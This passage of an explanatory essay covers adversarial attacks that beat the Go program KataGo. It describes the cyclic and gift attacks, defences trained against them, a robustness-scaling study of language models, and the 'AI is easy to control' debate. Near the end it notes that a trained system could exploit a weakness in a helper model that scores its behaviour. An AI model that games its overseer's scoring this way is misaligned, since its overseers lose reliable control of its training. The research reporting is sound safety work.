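That successor was the cyclic attack. The defence had created a weakness in seki, but this attack did not depend on any flaw the defence had introduced, since the adversary did at least as well against KataGo with the defence switched off.

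The dispute over dead stones does not arise in games played with the defence on, which usually continue until every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or to pass-alive territory, and then end automatically. In six example games on the same page, the adversary beat the defended version of Latest, playing without search, by 106.5 to 137.5 points after 345 to 385 moves. By then it had taken KataGo's stones off the board, which counts under Chinese, Japanese and Tromp–Taylor rules.

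## Human players, other Go programs and later defences

The cyclic adversary played about a million training games against KataGo and could run KataGo's network before every move, neither of which a person on a Go server can do. Kellin Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then tried the attack by hand.

### Pelrine's games

The strongest program on the KGS server at the time was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone unconnected with the team. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it, and also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* points out that a human professional given a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

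Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. By move 36 of the KataGo game, Pelrine had set up a small group for KataGo to surround, and by move 122 had enclosed the resulting ring. KataGo resigned at move 210. Pelrine followed the same plan in each game but with different moves.

Fifteen games is a small sample, so a score of 14 to 1 is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 68 to over 99 per cent. Even the low end would be remarkable against a program that professionals normally cannot beat. Because only one expert played these games, they show that a person can carry out the attack but not how hard it is to learn. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* put Pelrine at about 6 dan amateur, roughly equal to an international master in chess.

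Other players have since used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, so the method does not depend on a talent unique to Pelrine. But these players already knew what to aim for because the adversary had found it.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The team also ran the trained adversary, unchanged, against two programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Because the samples are small, the true rates could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent against Leela Zero and 1 to 8 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so many of its predictions must have been wrong.

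Tony Wang argued in the comments on the same essay that even these low win rates were too high for such a weak player. Someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank in the top 250, but this adversary loses to weak amateurs. Wang also confirmed that its wins came from the cyclic attack.

David Wu tested the programs more directly by giving them positions with rings already on the board. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudged these positions badly. Wu thought that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably beat it consistently. If so, the two win rates mostly reflect how much this adversary had specialised in beating KataGo, and understate how vulnerable the other programs are.

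### KataGo trains on the attack

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's public training run started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. Wu chose the positions from the team's games and spent hours adding contrasting versions, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

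This worked well against the existing adversary. The adversary won 118 of 2,000 games against a KataGo network released on 17 May 2023 when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

The team then trained the adversary against the updated networks for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used in its original training. Its win rate against the May 2023 network recovered to 47 per cent (188 of 400 games) at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in the example game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Against Latest, the retrained adversary's win rate fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

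Adversarial training had therefore increased the compute needed for the attack without removing the weakness. The team stopped training the attack because of a conference deadline, while its win rate was still rising. They roughly estimated by extrapolation that a 90 per cent win rate would take about 10,000 GPU-days, several times as much compute as the original attack. The team thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make KataGo require too much compute to exploit.

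### Three defences in 2024

Tseng and four colleagues at FAR AI and its partner universities took up that question in 2024, without Belrose. They wanted a program that would not make losing mistakes a human would avoid, and that no adversary trained with little compute could reliably beat. They also wanted extra search to overcome any weakness efficiently. They tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

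The first defence was KataGo's own adversarial training, which had continued since the ICML paper. One new adversary found an attack that doesn't involve rings, called the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the loss of the two stones brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it had trained under this rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

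Other adversaries again built rings of stones. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. KataGo had a stronger network by May, but another adversary beat it by building larger rings.

For the second defence, the researchers started from Latest and trained KataGo against the current adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary, far more than in the public run. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained on, at 256 visits. The attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defences.

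The final version still lost 42 per cent of its games to the last adversary at 65,536 visits. An adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defended program, beat it 81 per cent of the time at 512 visits. More search did help against this adversary, which won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. They estimated that the new program reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 per cent of its games against the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it, so convolution is unlikely to be the only cause of the weakness.

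| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
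| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Pelrine tried the new attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The team's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a win with the gift attack against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. With the first of the new cyclic attacks, Pelrine won at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. The larger ring was easier, and Pelrine won at 4,096 visits after two failures. These wins were selected, unlike the 14 wins in 15 games from 2023, so they show that a person can still beat the retrained KataGo but not how often.

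The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and the team described it that August as the strongest of its size. It had trained on the latest attacks for only about three months. Larger or later networks may do better. KataGo's robustness at the end of 2026 is therefore unknown, though the pattern up to 2024 gives little reason to assume that the weakness has gone.

### Does greater ability bring robustness?

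Wang, Gleave and their co-authors concluded that making a system more capable is not enough to make it robust. They had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is a contest, so a program that learns to play well also learns to resist an opponent, and the attacker can only make legal moves. If great strength does not produce robustness in Go, robustness would presumably be harder to achieve in messier settings.

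The failed defences are the best evidence for this view. KataGo trained on many examples of rings and still lost to variants that human players find no harder to handle. It seems to have learned particular kinds of ring but not the general rule.

The evidence suggests that greater capability gives some protection against attacks, but not enough. Without search, Latest did much better against random moves than an older KataGo network did. More search also reduced the win rate of nearly every attack.

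A July 2024 FAR AI study of language models, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, found similarly mixed results. The researchers trained models of different sizes to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and then added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen to cause mistakes. Larger models tended to resist these attacks better, but the effect was weak. Chance differences in training could outweigh a doubling of model size, and sometimes a tenfold increase.

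Size mattered more once the models had trained on the attacks. In a test on film reviews with a stronger version of the same attack, smaller models still failed about half the time after ten rounds of adversarial training, while larger ones failed less than 20 per cent of the time. But the largest model in these adversarial training tests had only about a billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

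### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes instead that the best programs are not superhuman if strong amateurs can beat them. Pelrine's nine-stone win is the best evidence for this. A weakness that made a program lose one game in a hundred would hardly matter, but Pelrine could win almost at will.

One commenter objected that a computer had found the winning strategy, using 7 to 14 per cent of the computation needed to train KataGo. The essay's author compared this to chess, where players prepare with computers and still get the credit for their wins. That seems fair for the match score. But KataGo was called "superhuman" because of its ratings in ordinary games, where it is still far stronger than any person. The word is accurate for average play but misleading if it suggests that no human can win.

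The essay's author was more troubled by what KataGo had failed to learn. Liberties and living groups are among Go's few basic concepts, and the author had been certain that any strong program would understand them. Some alignment researchers hope that different learners will arrive at the same concepts as people, which would make AI systems easier to understand. KataGo apparently learned something that matches the human concepts in almost every normal game but differs from them when stones form a ring.

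Wu thought this was less surprising, because a method that also works for rings has to remember which liberties it has already counted.

### Go and self-play as a special case

The result may also be better evidence about Go programs than about AI in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* lists other things that are difficult for these programs, including ladders, long chains of forced moves that run diagonally across the board. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but KataGo handles them only because Wu added a separate routine for them. Perhaps Go has an unusual number of patterns where a small detail on one side of the board decides a fight on the other.

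The other suspected cause is self-play, which every program known to have the cyclic weakness used, or probably used, in training. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training falls well short of that ideal. Wang noted that some researchers consider this failure textbook knowledge. Some other methods train a program against a varied population of opponents. Others aim directly at an unexploitable strategy, an approach one program used for the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues thought such methods might be more robust but did not test them in Go.

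In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removed some of the moves available to self-play agents in small games such as Leduc, a simplified form of poker. The attack did more damage when the agents trained by self-play than when they faced a fixed opponent, with losses of 0.975 and 0.841 respectively. Dropping moves at random as a defence reduced the agents' losses modestly, from 2.45 to 1.82, but a defence using a set of persistent random removals did not help. These results add to the suspicion about self-play, but the Go adversaries could not remove their opponents' available moves.

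Self-play may explain why a program as strong as KataGo has a weakness that an amateur can exploit. But it cannot fully explain poor robustness in general, because image classifiers and language models also fail under attack, and most of them don't learn through self-play.

### Belrose's case that AI is easy to control

In late 2023, Belrose and Quintin Pope published the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, a more pessimistic researcher, disputed this estimate in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. One of Belrose and Pope's main arguments is that neural networks are "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. They also count jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, as a form of control, because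 people use them to make the model do what they want.

Belrose does not appear to have said how the Go result bears on this case, so the arguments on both sides here are inferences from the experiments.

The result counts against the white-box argument in one respect. KataGo's network was public and its developers had full access to it, but the weakness was found only when a team trained an adversary that could not read the weights. The team later found parts of the network that respond to rings but did not work out how to repair them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* points out more generally that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them, and that research into their meaning is slow. KataGo is relevant even though it is not a language model, because Belrose has said that the argument covers any system that developers align by directly optimising its internals.

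KataGo's failure was one of skill, not goals, because it was playing to win throughout but misjudged which stones were safe. People who fear losing control of AI mostly worry about systems that skilfully pursue the wrong goal, and nothing in these games resembles that. A pessimist could reply that training shapes a system's goals as well as its skills, so its goals might also look right in ordinary situations and go wrong in rare ones. That is possible, but the Go experiments do not test it.

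The attack also shows how much an attacker gains by practising against a network that does not change. Developers usually have the same advantage, because they can freeze a model, copy it and test it millions of times before release, while the model cannot do the same to them. This supports Belrose and Pope's case, provided that developers do the testing and do not treat a failed search for weaknesses as proof of safety.

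In many alignment proposals, a second "helper" model steers the main system's training by scoring its behaviour. If the helper has a weakness, the main system can get a higher score by exploiting it than by doing what people want, as *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* points out. FAR AI made this problem a research priority in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

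Developers could keep using new human judgements to correct the helper's errors as the main system finds them. The work by Tseng and colleagues gives this some support, since defending against each known attack took little effort compared with finding a new one. But none of their defences withstood a newly trained adversary.
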